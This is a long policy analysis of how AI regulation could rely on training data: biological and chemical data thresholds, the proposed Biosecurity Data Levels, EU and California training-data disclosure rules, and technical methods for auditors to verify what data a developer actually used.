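The developer can also change the token count without changing the data. If its software groups three sequence letters into each token, the trillion letters become 333 billion tokens, or 25% of the tokens in the data set.

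Tokens seen in training are probably the best of these units because the threshold is set in compute, and each token takes about the same amount of compute. The sequences' 67% share of tokens is therefore also about their share of the training compute.

Any test based on a share is easy to evade, though. Heim and Koessler argue that compute thresholds are hard to get around because a developer who cuts compute will generally get a less capable model. But a developer can lower a share by adding other data. In the example, another trillion tokens of text would bring the share of tokens seen down to 50%. That would take a third more compute, and the model would probably know just as much about proteins.

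Developers also have good reasons, unrelated to evasion, to mix types of data. Galactica, a scientific language model with 120 billion parameters, was trained on protein and gene databases as well as papers, using more than 10^23 operations. Epoch AI concludes that it probably fell outside the biological rule because most of its data was text. Epoch AI also estimates that all the roughly 7 billion known protein sequences, at 200 letters each, would come to about 1.4 trillion tokens. A general model trained on ten trillion tokens could include them all, and they would make up only 14% of its data. If training took 10^25 operations in total, 1.4 × 10^24 of them would be used on proteins. That is 14 times the biological threshold, but the developer would not have to report the model.

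One solution is to drop the share and count only the operations used to train on the listed type of data. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on two trillion sequence tokens takes 1.2 × 10^23 operations, so the model would be covered however much text the developer added. But this test covers large general models very easily. A model the size of Llama 3 405B would be covered if sequences took up only about 0.26% of its training compute.

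A rule also has to specify whether it counts a model's whole training history or each stage separately. If a developer takes a language model trained on 15 trillion tokens of text and trains it further on one trillion tokens of protein sequences, the sequences are about 6% of the total but 100% of the last stage. Researchers have already done this kind of further training on a small scale, fine-tuning a Llama model on instructions about proteins to produce Llama-molinst-protein-7b.

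Even a precise share of biological sequence data would not separate dangerous biology from the rest, because the category includes the genomes of wheat and yeast. In UniProtKB, a major protein database, 97% of entries come from cellular organisms and 2% from viruses, and only some of those viruses cause disease. A model trained only on plant sequences could exceed the threshold, and a small model trained on measurements of dangerous viruses could stay far below it.

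### Biosecurity Data Levels

A proposal from February 2026 sorts biological data much more finely, into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs). Two of its originators explain in a podcast interview, *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity* (Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield, 2026), that it grew out of a meeting for the 50th anniversary of the 1975 Asilomar conference on the safety of genetic engineering. More than 100 researchers endorsed controls on data after that meeting. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, argues for such controls. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, by an overlapping group (Bloomfield and colleagues), develops the five levels.

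| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not covered below, which is the vast majority of biological data | Open |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect animals, plants or fungi | Managed, with logs and download limits |
| BDL-2 | Host range, spread between species, stability and evasion of detection, for viral families that could cause pandemics in animals | Users with accredited identities |
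| BDL-3 | Transmissibility, virulence, immune evasion and resistance to treatment, for viral families likely to infect humans | Approved uses, in a secure environment |
| BDL-4 | How variants become more transmissible, more virulent or better at evading immunity than known natural strains, for families likely to cause human pandemics | Pre-screened users, in a secure environment |

The levels depend on what a model could be expected to learn from the data, so data about the same virus can fall into several levels. The plain genome of a virus that infects humans is BDL-1. The same genome labelled with measurements of how well the virus evades antibodies is BDL-3, and data on variants that evade antibodies better than natural strains can be BDL-4. These levels are unrelated to the similarly named biosafety levels used for laboratories.

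At the two highest levels, researchers would work in a trusted research environment, a secure computing system where they run their code on the data without downloading it. Staff check the results before releasing them. If a researcher trains a model there on highly hazardous data, the system should also prevent them from exporting the model's parameters. Health researchers in England already use such a system, OpenSAFELY, to study patient records, though not to train large AI models.

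The proposed law would apply only to newly created data. A new, independent Pathogen Data Board would write the classification rules, and the scientist leading a project would classify its data before collecting any. A local committee would then review the decision within a guaranteed time, and the scientist could appeal. The rules would also cover private companies, unlike many US research rules, which bind only institutions receiving government money.

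The definitions are not yet precise enough to use in a rule. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise existing US research policies for relying on scientists' judgements of what is "reasonably anticipated", which will differ from person to person, but their own levels use the same phrase. They acknowledge the general problem and expect the Board to replace the descriptions with objective lists of viral families, measurements and quantities of data. Until those lists exist, two competent scientists could easily place the same data set at different levels.

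A more fundamental problem is that models may learn enough from plain sequences that the levels would need revision, as Bloomfield and colleagues warn. When Black and colleagues fine-tuned Evo 2 on sequences from human-infecting viruses (110 of them, according to Chan and colleagues), the model became better at identifying coronavirus variants that evade immunity. This is a small sign of the problem, because the model improved on a BDL-3 property, immune evasion, by training on sequences, which are BDL-1 data. If this effect grows with better models, the higher levels will protect less than they appear to, and restricting new data won't help much because billions of sequences are already public.

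### The case for open data

Scientists who favour open data have good reasons to worry about any such scheme, because the same information can often be used for both attack and defence. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team at Google DeepMind investigates suspicious use of its models, points out in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) that the knowledge behind a bioweapon also helps people make a vaccine or an antidote. Similarly, data on how a virus evades antibodies is useful to people designing better ones.

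The proposal would control access to the data instead of destroying it or keeping it secret. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, one of its authors, told Axios that legitimate researchers should have access, but that nobody should post such data where no one can track who downloads it (quoted in Newsmax's *Scientists*, 2026). Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) adds that the proposal would restrict only a narrow band of data, and that Pannu is worried about specialised biological models, not off-the-shelf versions of ChatGPT or Claude.

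Supporters also cite medical privacy, where scientists broadly accept that they need permission to use sensitive records. But Bloomfield and colleagues note that committees at the US National Institutes of Health can take months to decide on requests for genetic data, that researchers have found some decisions arbitrary, and that appealing is difficult or impossible. They therefore want deadlines and an independent appeal. This seems sound in principle, but it depends on the government paying for enough qualified reviewers.

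Delay matters most in an epidemic. In January 2020, the public release of the new coronavirus's genome let vaccine developers start work within days. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant and ongoing outbreak. But open sharing is especially valuable in the first weeks, when officials may not yet know whether an outbreak is significant. An exception that needs a committee's approval could come too late, so a better one would take effect automatically and let officials reimpose controls later.

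Researchers in poorer countries could lose the most, because they can't easily build secure environments with enough computing power to train AI models. The *Science* paper calls on governments not to exclude them, and Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to fund a shared platform that charges its users. That could work for a small American laboratory. It's less clear who would pay the fees for a laboratory in, say, Senegal, or whether scientists there would accept a foreign board deciding whether they may use data on viruses from their own region.

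The objectors can overlook a benefit to openness. If the data needed to make an open model dangerous is hard to get, developers have less reason to keep the model closed.

### Where to apply the rule

A rule based on data type can set a lower compute threshold for a listed type, as the 2023 order did, or impose a duty on any model that trained on listed data, whatever its compute. It can also control the data before a developer gets it, as the BDL proposal would. These approaches cover quite different models. The comparison below uses the order's compute threshold, treats all data at BDL-1 or above as listed, and applies control at source only to new data.

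| Model | Lower compute threshold | Any use of listed data | Control at source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant and bacterial genomes, 2 × 10^23 FLOP | Covered | Not covered | Data stays open |
| New measurements of mutations in a human virus, 10^21 FLOP | Not covered | Covered | Developer needs approval |
| General language model, 14% protein sequences including public viral ones, 10^25 FLOP | Not covered | Covered | Existing data stays open |

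A compute threshold is the easiest to apply because developers can calculate before training whether a model will exceed it. But both models in the table that were trained on viral data fell below the threshold. Heim and Koessler accept that some low-compute models could pose serious risks, and suggest that rules separate from those for general-purpose models can partly address these risks. That supports a separate rule for biological models, but not necessarily one based on compute.

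A duty triggered by listed data matches the reason for concern most closely, but applying it to "any" such data would cover too many models. About 2% of UniProtKB's 252 million entries are viral, so nearly every protein model trained on the database would be covered unless its developer removed those roughly 5 million entries. General models would also be covered by accident, because a web crawl will contain some viral sequences in the text of scientific papers. The rule needs a minimum quantity, or a test of whether the developer included the data deliberately. It could also vary the duty by level, with a short notification for BDL-1 and a full safety evaluation for BDL-3 and BDL-4.

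Such a rule would also miss some models that never trained on the listed data. Chan and colleagues describe tests in which ESM3 reconstructed known hazardous proteins from partial sequences and structures in a large share of attempts, even though its developers had removed such sequences from the training data. So avoiding the listed data should not automatically exempt a developer from every duty.

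Controlling data at its source affects people whom a reporting rule can't reach. A developer may leave viral data out of an open model's training data, but someone else can fine-tune the model on public viral data without telling a regulator. Controlling the source is also practical because laboratory measurements are expensive and take expertise to produce. CSET's *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO* notes that the US government owns, funds or supports many biological databases, including some of the largest collections of DNA sequences, protein structures and chemical properties. Executive Order 14110 took a version of this approach by ordering agencies to review the security risks of releasing federal data that could help people develop biological weapons, among other threats.

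Data controls cannot reverse a leak, because a stolen file can be copied indefinitely. Controls in one country also do little if a laboratory elsewhere publishes similar measurements. Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, considers it unresolved whether controls limited to human pathogens would be enough or would have to cover broader biological data. Her organisation has also proposed controlling access to biological AI tools according to their risk, which *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) presents as a complement to controlling data.

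Source control also helps assessors, because every approval leaves a record of who obtained which data. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026) describes a US National Academies report that treats biological data as the leading indicator of new AI capabilities, and finds that good data sets are scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures. If a company gets permission to use a rare set of BDL-3 measurements, a regulator knows to look at its next model before training has finished. The approval record is an earlier and more specific signal than the token count in the AI Act's Annex XIII.

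The best approach for biology is probably to combine source control for new BDL-3 and BDL-4 data with a duty to notify when a model trains on more than a small amount of listed data. A lower compute threshold would be a backstop for very large sequence models, which might generalise in ways the lists don't cover. This threshold should count the operations used to train on sequences, not the sequences' share of the training data.

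### Chemical and cyber data

Dangerous data is harder to identify in chemistry than in biology. MegaSyn, a drug-discovery model, was designed to avoid toxic molecules. When researchers reversed that goal, it generated tens of thousands of potentially toxic candidates in under six hours, including known chemical warfare agents and new compounds that it predicted would be at least as deadly. The model needed toxicity data to be useful for medicine, so a duty triggered by such data would cover much of the pharmaceutical industry. A compute threshold would probably miss such a small model.

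A narrow version of source control could still work. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lists toxic chemicals and their precursors, so a government could restrict new, detailed measurements of those chemicals and closely related ones. This would do little to protect against new compounds that a model designs from ordinary toxicity data. For those, controlling how people use the model makes more sense than controlling its training data.

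A rule for cyber data is even harder to write, because code makes up a substantial part of most general models' training data, and the code that reveals a security flaw is the same code a programmer needs to fix it. Published descriptions of flaws help attackers, but defenders also rely on them every day. The 2023 order's review of federal data also covered data that could aid autonomous cyberattacks, and it recognised that harmless data sets can become risky in combination. That problem is particularly serious for software, where attackers can combine many separate public facts to build an attack.

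Source control also depends on data being expensive to produce, and much cyber data isn't. A developer can set up a simulated network, let a model attack it thousands of times and train on the successful attempts, without a laboratory or outside data. A lower compute threshold for models trained "primarily" on code would mostly catch programming assistants.

A duty triggered by listed data could carry over if the list is very short. The list might cover private collections of working attacks on unpatched software, and training tasks that reward a model for breaking into systems. These tasks are easier to define than they sound, because reinforcement learning needs an automatic checker. If the checker rewards gaining unauthorised access to a simulated machine, the developer is deliberately training that ability, whatever share of the training tokens the tasks make up.

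## What developers must disclose about their data

A regulator must know what data a model was trained on before it can apply a rule about dangerous data or judge that the data is unusually good. The developer knows this in detail, because its engineers chose the share of each type of data, set the filters and usually ran experiments to compare the options. An assessor starts with what the developer has published, can then ask for confidential documentation, and in the EU can use legal powers to demand more.

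### The EU's public summary

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content. Providers must use a template from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The Commission published the template in July 2025 in its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). It covers data from every stage of training, and providers of open-source models must fill it in too. Providers must publish the summary by the day a new model enters the EU market, but they have until 2 August 2027 for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025.

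| Part of the template | What the provider must state | What an assessor can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Overview (1.3) | A size band for each modality, with a general description of content and languages | Rough size, and broad types such as source code |
| Public data sets (2.1) | Names of the large ones, and how the provider selected parts of them | Something about quality, if researchers have tested the same data |
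| Licensed data (2.2.1) | Yes or no, and the modalities | That the provider may have data its rivals lack |
| Other private data (2.2.2) | Names if publicly known, otherwise a general description | Possibly the subject |
| Crawled data (2.3) | Crawlers, dates, kinds of website, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content | Specialist sources, but not the amount from each |
| User data (2.4) | Yes or no, with the services and modalities | Whether the model learned from users' conversations |
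| Synthetic data (2.5) | Names of the models that generated it, if they are on the market, and information about any others | Whether a stronger model taught this one |
| Other sources (2.6) | A description in words | Possibly examples that people wrote for the purpose |
| Processing (3) | How the provider respects copyright opt-outs and removes illegal content | Very little |

The three size bands for text are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. The middle band spans a factor of 10,000, so it would include both phi-1's 7 billion tokens and a collection of 9 trillion. The provider counts the data after filtering but before training, so repeated passes don't add to the total. A provider that trains on about 15 trillion tokens by making four passes over DCLM-Baseline's 3.8 trillion therefore ticks the middle band, while one that makes a single pass over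 11 trillion tokens ticks the top band.

A provider must name a public data set only if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data sets used for the same modality. A provider that uses 12 trillion tokens of public text can therefore leave any public text data set of up to 360 billion tokens unnamed, though it must still describe the smaller ones in general terms. Marosi and Antal's Rust experiment suggests that a data set of that size could cover a whole specialist subject.

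The biggest gap in disclosure is probably licensed data. The provider only has to tick a box for such data, even if it has licensed a large collection of chemistry papers that its rivals lack.

The summary's purpose helps explain these gaps. The Commission's notice lists copyright, data protection, non-discrimination, linguistic diversity and fair competition among its aims, and only briefly mentions researchers who study risks. For a novelist who wants to know whether a company trained on her book, it hardly matters whether novels were 1% or 5% of the mixture. The Commission therefore doesn't require the exact mix of sources, and it deliberately left providers' curation methods confidential. The part on removing illegal content excludes data selection done "to increase the capability of the model".

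The field for synthetic data is the most useful for judging capability, because the quality of such data depends heavily on which model produced it. But the provider doesn't have to say how much synthetic data it used or what the data is about. It can also leave out models used only to clean or enrich data, and it's unclear whether rewriting web pages counts as enriching them. The template has no separate field for reinforcement learning tasks with automatic checks. A provider would presumably describe these tasks under "other sources", without having to say how many there were or how hard they were.

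A summary is also weak evidence that a subject is missing from the data. A developer that filtered out dual-use biology, as O'Brien and colleagues did, could say so in an optional box but isn't required to. If a summary doesn't mention biology, an assessor shouldn't draw conclusions about how much of it the data contained.

### How providers have filled in the template

Providers were slow to publish summaries of their training content. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five by 12 January 2026, none from a major provider. The number rose quickly around the start of enforcement on 2 August. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin that includes two of the three researchers, found 39 by 7 August and 80 by early December.

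AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* web page, which tracks these summaries, also lists 46 models that seem to need a summary but don't have one. This count is preliminary, and some providers may disagree with it because one summary can cover several models if its content is the same for all of them.

The lab grades each summary for transparency and for usefulness. Small developers of open models, such as the French company Pleias, got most of the top grades. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got C or C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness. Microsoft's Phi-4 got the lowest pair of grades, a D and an F, even though the phi models are the standard example of what carefully made data can do. The usefulness grade measures how useful a summary is to people who want to enforce their rights, so a summary with an A could still contain very little information about capability.

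According to AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), no provider had listed the domains it crawled, although the template explicitly requires this. Most named Common Crawl but not the versions they used, so nobody could look up which pages were in the data. The lab's notes on *Claude Opus 5* add that Anthropic's summary names no data set except Common Crawl and doesn't list the models that generated its synthetic data. An assessor would have found these missing details the most helpful.

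### What one summary reveals

The overview in OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, gives an assessor a size band and a description of the data's sources and content. For text, OpenAI ticked the top size band and described a multilingual mixture of public data, data from partnerships, synthetic data and human-generated text. Its examples of content include general web pages, reference materials, technical documentation and source code.

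| Part of the text entry | What an assessor can infer | What the entry leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10 trillion tokens | The model has probably seen a very wide range of subjects | The actual number, how many passes, and whether the text was any good |
| Source code and technical documentation | The model can probably program, so programming is worth testing | The share of code, and whether it included material on attacking software |
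| Reference materials | Some factual knowledge in many fields | Whether there was much advanced chemistry or biology |
| Data from partnerships | OpenAI may have text that other developers lack | The subject, the amount and the partners |
| Synthetic data | Another model's abilities may have shaped this one | Which model, how much data and for which tasks |
| Multilingual | The model can probably work in several languages | How well it does in any one of them |

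Most of the inferences in the middle column would hold for any recent large language model, so they barely help an assessor judge whether Astra is unusual. The size band isn't enough to estimate compute either. By the usual formula, one pass over 10 trillion tokens exceeds 10^25 FLOP if the model uses more than about 170 billion parameters on each token, but the template has no field for the number of parameters. Maynard, who compiles these summaries, notes that an open model with 3 billion parameters was listed in the same band as Grok 4.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Training a model of that size on 10 trillion tokens would take only about 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a fiftieth of the 10^25 threshold.

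In OpenAI's summaries for two older models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2, the text entries give the same size band as the newest model's entry and nearly the same description, apart from the model's name. The data may have hardly changed between the three models, or the wording may be broad enough to cover large changes. Either way, an assessor couldn't use the text entry to explain why the newest model is more capable than the oldest.

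### California's AB 2013

California has a similar law, Assembly Bill 2013, in force since 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI systems that Californians can use to publish a "high-level summary" of their data sets. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) describes the summary as covering at least twelve listed topics. These include whether the data contains copyrighted works or personal information, according to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026).

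But a few of the twelve come closer to addressing data quality than anything in the EU template. A developer must describe how its data sets further the system's intended purpose, and say whether it cleaned or processed the data and why. An honest, specific answer could be quite informative, for example that the developer kept only the top 10% of web pages by educational score because this improved science results. "We removed low-quality content to improve performance" would be much less informative, but a developer could easily argue that it is enough for a high-level summary. The law also allows general ranges for the number of data points and doesn't require developers to disclose the share of each type.

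Elon Musk's company xAI sued in December 2025 to stop the law. xAI called it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and argued that its data sets are valuable because they are not public, according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that xAI relied on the First, Fifth and 14th Amendments, whose protections include speech, property and due process.

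On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law during the case because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win (PPC Land, 2026). xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a campaign group's page on the case, said in July that an opinion was likely later in the year and that Anthropic and OpenAI were already working to comply. xAI has meanwhile published an EU summary for Grok 4.5, so it can evidently describe its data in broad terms when a law requires it, but covering California's more specific topics might still reveal a secret.

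### Measured transparency

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) provides the best measurements of how much companies disclose. It scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, using each company's flagship model as of May 2025. The average total was about 41, down from 58 a year earlier. Scores fell partly because 55 of the indicators were new and some others were stricter, but some companies also stopped publishing information they used to give.

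Training data was one of the weakest areas. The average score was 31% for how companies acquired their data and 15% for the properties of the data, which was the lowest-scoring area and is the most relevant here. Its five indicators cover size, languages, subject areas, outside access to the data, and whether the description is detailed enough for someone else to reproduce the data.

Eight of the 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, scored zero on all five indicators. IBM scored 100%, and the other 12 companies averaged about 8%. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta disclosed only the size of their data. Writer, a company that builds AI for businesses, satisfied two indicators. Only IBM and possibly Writer disclosed the shares of different subject areas in their data, which is the indicator closest to the data mixture.

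No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests used to evaluate its model. Assessors need that information to rule out contamination as the cause of a high benchmark score.

The index covers flagship models chosen as of May 2025, before the EU duty to publish summaries applied. The summaries have since provided a size band and a list of broad content types for companies that had disclosed neither, which is a small improvement.

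### Annex XI and the Model Documentation Form

Providers must also keep more detailed technical documentation, which they don't have to publish. Under Annex XI of the AI Act, it must cover at least the type and provenance of the training data, how the provider obtained, selected and curated it, the number of data points, and their scope and main characteristics. It must also include the number of parameters, the training compute, and the main design choices with the reasons for them.

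The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary way to show compliance, turns this list into a Model Documentation Form. A provider lists the data's modalities and types of source, then briefly describes how it selected the data, which domains the data covers (such as law or healthcare) and how it cleaned or transformed the data. The AI Office and national authorities see this information only if they ask for it. Companies that build products on the model get a shorter version.

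Providers must describe curation here, which the public summary does not require. An assessor can also learn more by combining the fields than by reading each one separately. Suppose a provider reports 70 billion parameters, 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP and 3.8 trillion tokens of data. The first two figures imply about 15 trillion tokens seen in training, so the model must have gone through the data about four times. If the provider's description mentions only one pass, the assessor can ask about the discrepancy.

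The form still doesn't require the share of each type in the mixture, the filter settings or the results of any data ablations. A provider could write that it "removed duplicates and selected high-quality web text with a classifier". That description would be accurate for DCLM-Baseline, for FineWeb-Edu and for a private dataset made with a much better filter.

Some open-source models are exempt from parts of the documentation duty unless they count as having systemic risk, although the duties on copyright and the public summary still apply (Arab 48). Unusually good data might push an open model into the systemic-risk category even if its training compute is below the threshold. Its provider may then have no technical documentation to hand over until after the Commission has designated it, though the assessor would need the information before then.

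### Information requests and model evaluations

Under Article 91, the Commission can require a provider to hand over its documentation and any other information needed to assess its compliance with the Act. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers (Mondaq, *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). If the answers aren't enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission can also restrict access to a model and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), whichever is higher (European Commission notice).

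An assessor could use Article 91 to request information that the forms leave out. The most useful figures would be the number of tokens of each type the model was trained on at each stage, and the amount of synthetic data from each teacher model. The developer's own ablation results might be even more useful, because the developer has probably already compared its data with public alternatives to decide what to train on, at larger scales than a regulator could afford.

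The legal basis for such a request is less certain when the Commission is only considering a designation. A request that checks compliance has to relate to a duty the provider already has, and the provider of a small open model has few. A better route is through the Act's scientific panel, which can ask the Commission to request information the panel needs for its own work, including its advice on classifying models.

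The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August 2026. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives it as 24 August. Mätzler, who wrote the latter, may have seen the requests, because his law firm represents providers. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training content and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Arab 48 connected the figure of 30 with the safety review, but Mondaq's account is more detailed and seems more likely to be right.

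The second set is the first known use of these powers to get information about training data, and it was for copyright purposes. The companies had to explain how they follow EU copyright rules and supply the missing summaries. Even a full response would therefore contain the same size bands and general descriptions as the summaries already published. Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk were also asked about their extra duties under Article 55, which covers evaluating models and reducing systemic risks. There is no public sign that anyone has been asked about the quality or mixture of their data to classify a model.

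Article 92 gives the AI Office access to the model through an interface or other technical means, which can include source code. It doesn't expressly mention the training data. An evaluation can therefore show that a model is good at chemistry without showing whether training on chemistry papers was the cause. The reports so far concern requests for information, not evaluations. In September the Commission was still building secure environments for testing the most advanced models itself, and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

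### Trade secrets and disclosure in confidence

Developers have a reasonable argument against publishing much more. A compute total is of little use to a rival, who still has to buy the chips, but a published data recipe is easy to copy. The Apple researchers trained over 500 models to measure their selection method. If a private method of the same kind has a multiplier of 2, a competitor who reads the details can get the same result with half the compute and without running the experiments. Requiring developers to publish every such recipe could also discourage them from looking for better ones.

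This argument is stronger for exact filter settings than for broad facts, such as whether a model trained on licensed chemistry papers. Commercial secrecy is probably not the only motive, since Wan and colleagues point out that copyright lawsuits also give companies a reason to reveal less about their data. They also argue that the wide range of scores shows that transparency is largely a company's choice. IBM's perfect score on data partly supports this, but IBM sells fairly small models to businesses and likely has less to lose from disclosure than a frontier company.

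The usual reply is that a regulator can receive the information in confidence. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets, to ask only for what is strictly necessary and to keep it secure. Medicines regulators have similarly read manufacturing details for decades that a company's rivals never see. The Commission's decision to leave curation methods out of the public summary doesn't prevent the AI Office from asking about them privately.

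I think this reply is convincing for the task of classifying models.

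## Checking what a developer says about its data

A regulator that receives a data recipe in confidence still has to decide whether to believe it. A developer close to designation has a reason to make its data look worse than it was, and even an honest developer may not know everything its crawlers collected.

Suppose a developer gives an auditor a corpus of 15 trillion tokens. It says that it trained its model on this corpus, that it used nothing else, and that the corpus is ordinary web text with no virology. The auditor needs different evidence for each claim. The developer may have trained the model on a different corpus, or on this one plus a private collection it didn't mention. Or the corpus may be authentic and complete but contain thousands of virology papers that the developer's software labelled as web pages.

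### Reading a sample

The simplest check is to read a sample of the data. This tests the developer's description of the data but can't show whether the model was trained on that data.

If a type of document makes up a share p of the corpus and the auditor draws n documents at random, the chance of missing the type is (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one example, n has to be about 3/p. A type that makes up 1 in 10,000 documents therefore takes about 30,000 draws, or 500 hours at a minute per document.

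An auditor who finds no data of a given type in a sample of 30,000 documents still can't say that the type is absent from the corpus. It could make up 1 in 10,000 documents. In a corpus of 15 billion documents of 1,000 tokens each, that would be 1.5 million documents and 1.5 billion tokens, enough for a large specialist library.

A classifier can go through many more documents than people can, but it produces many false alarms when the type of document it looks for is rare. If 100 of a million documents are virology papers, a classifier that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everything else will flag 95 virology papers and about 10,000 other documents. Fewer than 1 in 100 of the flagged documents are then virology papers. The classifier is still useful, because a person can check about 10,100 documents much faster than a million.

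The share of flagged documents (about 1%) is a poor estimate of the share of virology (0.01%) because it is roughly 100 times too high. The auditor can correct for false alarms, but only if they know the false-alarm rate almost exactly. If they believed the classifier wrongly flagged 0.9% of non-virology documents when the real rate was 1%, they would estimate the virology share at about 0.12%, about 12 times the true share.

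An auditor should ask for the training data by stage and by source, and sample each part, because small fine-tuning sets are hard to find in a pooled sample. If a developer mixed s1's 1,000 worked solutions into 15 billion other documents, an auditor would need to sample about 45 million documents at random to have a 95% chance of seeing one of the solutions. If the developer listed the data for each training stage separately, the auditor could read all 1,000.

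A small random sample is enough to estimate what share of the training data covers a broad topic. If 30 of 1,000 randomly chosen documents are about chemistry, the true share is probably between 2% and 4%. But the auditor has to draw the sample, and the developer has to commit to a final version of the corpus beforehand. Otherwise, the developer could remove awkward documents first.

### Committing to the data before training

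A developer can commit to a particular corpus without revealing it by sending the regulator a cryptographic hash of it. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. Changing one letter of the file changes the string, and nobody can feasibly find another file that gives the same string, so the developer can't later swap the file without the regulator noticing.

The hash alone doesn't show that the file trained the model. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed a way to connect the two:

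1. Before training, the developer hashes every document, joins the results end to end with a random number r of its choice, and hashes the whole string again. This gives seed = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₙ) ∘ r), where H is the hash function and ∘ means joining.
2. The seed determines the model's random starting parameters and the order of the documents. Changing a single letter in one document would produce a completely different order.
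3. During training, the developer saves copies of the parameters, called checkpoints, as most developers already do.
4. Afterwards, the developer gives the auditor the data, code, settings and checkpoints. The auditor recalculates the seed and confirms the starting parameters and the order.
5. The auditor tests whether each checkpoint fits the documents that supposedly came just before it.
6. The auditor reruns the training between a few pairs of checkpoints and compares the results. Small differences between chips prevent an exact match, so the auditor has to allow some tolerance.

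Step 5 relies on the fact that a model is briefly better at predicting documents it has just seen. Choi and colleagues measure this as

memorisation = average loss on held-out documents − loss on this document

The value should peak at the checkpoint right after the model trains on the document, then fade. If a developer invents a checkpoint or claims data it never used, the peak is missing.

Testing 1% of the documents this way takes about 1.3% of the original training compute. For the example model with 70 billion parameters, that is about 8 × 10^22 FLOP, more than the Apple researchers used for each of their 7-billion-parameter models. If the developer saved 100 evenly spaced checkpoints, rerunning 10 of the segments between them would take another 10% of the training compute.

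In experiments with the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, the tests detected transcripts that joined two different training runs. They could also distinguish an honest segment from one in which the developer had skipped 5% of the documents. The memorisation effect appeared in Pythia, a family of open models, at sizes up to a billion parameters, and was clearer in larger models.

Hidden additions are harder to catch, because the auditor can't test for documents that the developer hasn't handed over. When Choi and colleagues secretly added 5% of program code to one segment, the memorisation test did not detect it. But the parameters moved unusually far in that segment, and a rerun exposed the mismatch. A developer could avoid this movement by skipping as much declared data as it adds, and the auditor would then have to rerun the right segments to catch it. If the hidden data is in 5 of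 100 segments, rerunning 10 at random catches it 42% of the time. If it is in half of them, the auditor is almost certain to catch it.

*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes another trick, in which a developer trains on a private collection before training on the declared data. The seed prevents this because training has to start from the random parameters it produces. But the developer must create the seed before training, so a regulator can't require this step for a model that has already been trained.

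The seed also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its data during training and nobody can hash it in advance. This is a serious gap, given how much such training has contributed to recent reasoning models. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) adds that the developer has to disclose its data, parameters and code to the auditor. Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on an isolated computer cluster that both sides trust and letting only hashes leave it.

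### Training in secure hardware

Some chips can run a program in a protected area that even the machine's owner can't read or alter. In a process called attestation, the chip records hashes of the program, its input data and the resulting model, and signs the record with a key that never leaves the chip. The auditor checks the signature against reference values from the chip's manufacturer, such as Intel or Nvidia, and so has to trust that company instead of the developer.

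Training data is too large for protected memory, so training programs read it from ordinary disks, where someone could alter it after it is checked and before it is used. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) solves this by hashing each record as the program reads it and multiplying the hashes together. Programs read the records in random order, but the product is the same in any order. Each hash also covers the record's position in the data set, so nobody can swap two records unnoticed.

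They built the system on an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100, and report that it adds less than 11% to the time for common operations, on top of any slowdown from the chips' secure mode. Their example of full training was GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, and the largest model they fine-tuned was a Llama model with 8 billion. *Atlas* (2025) cites a separate system that fine-tuned Llama 2 models in secure hardware with less than 10% overhead.

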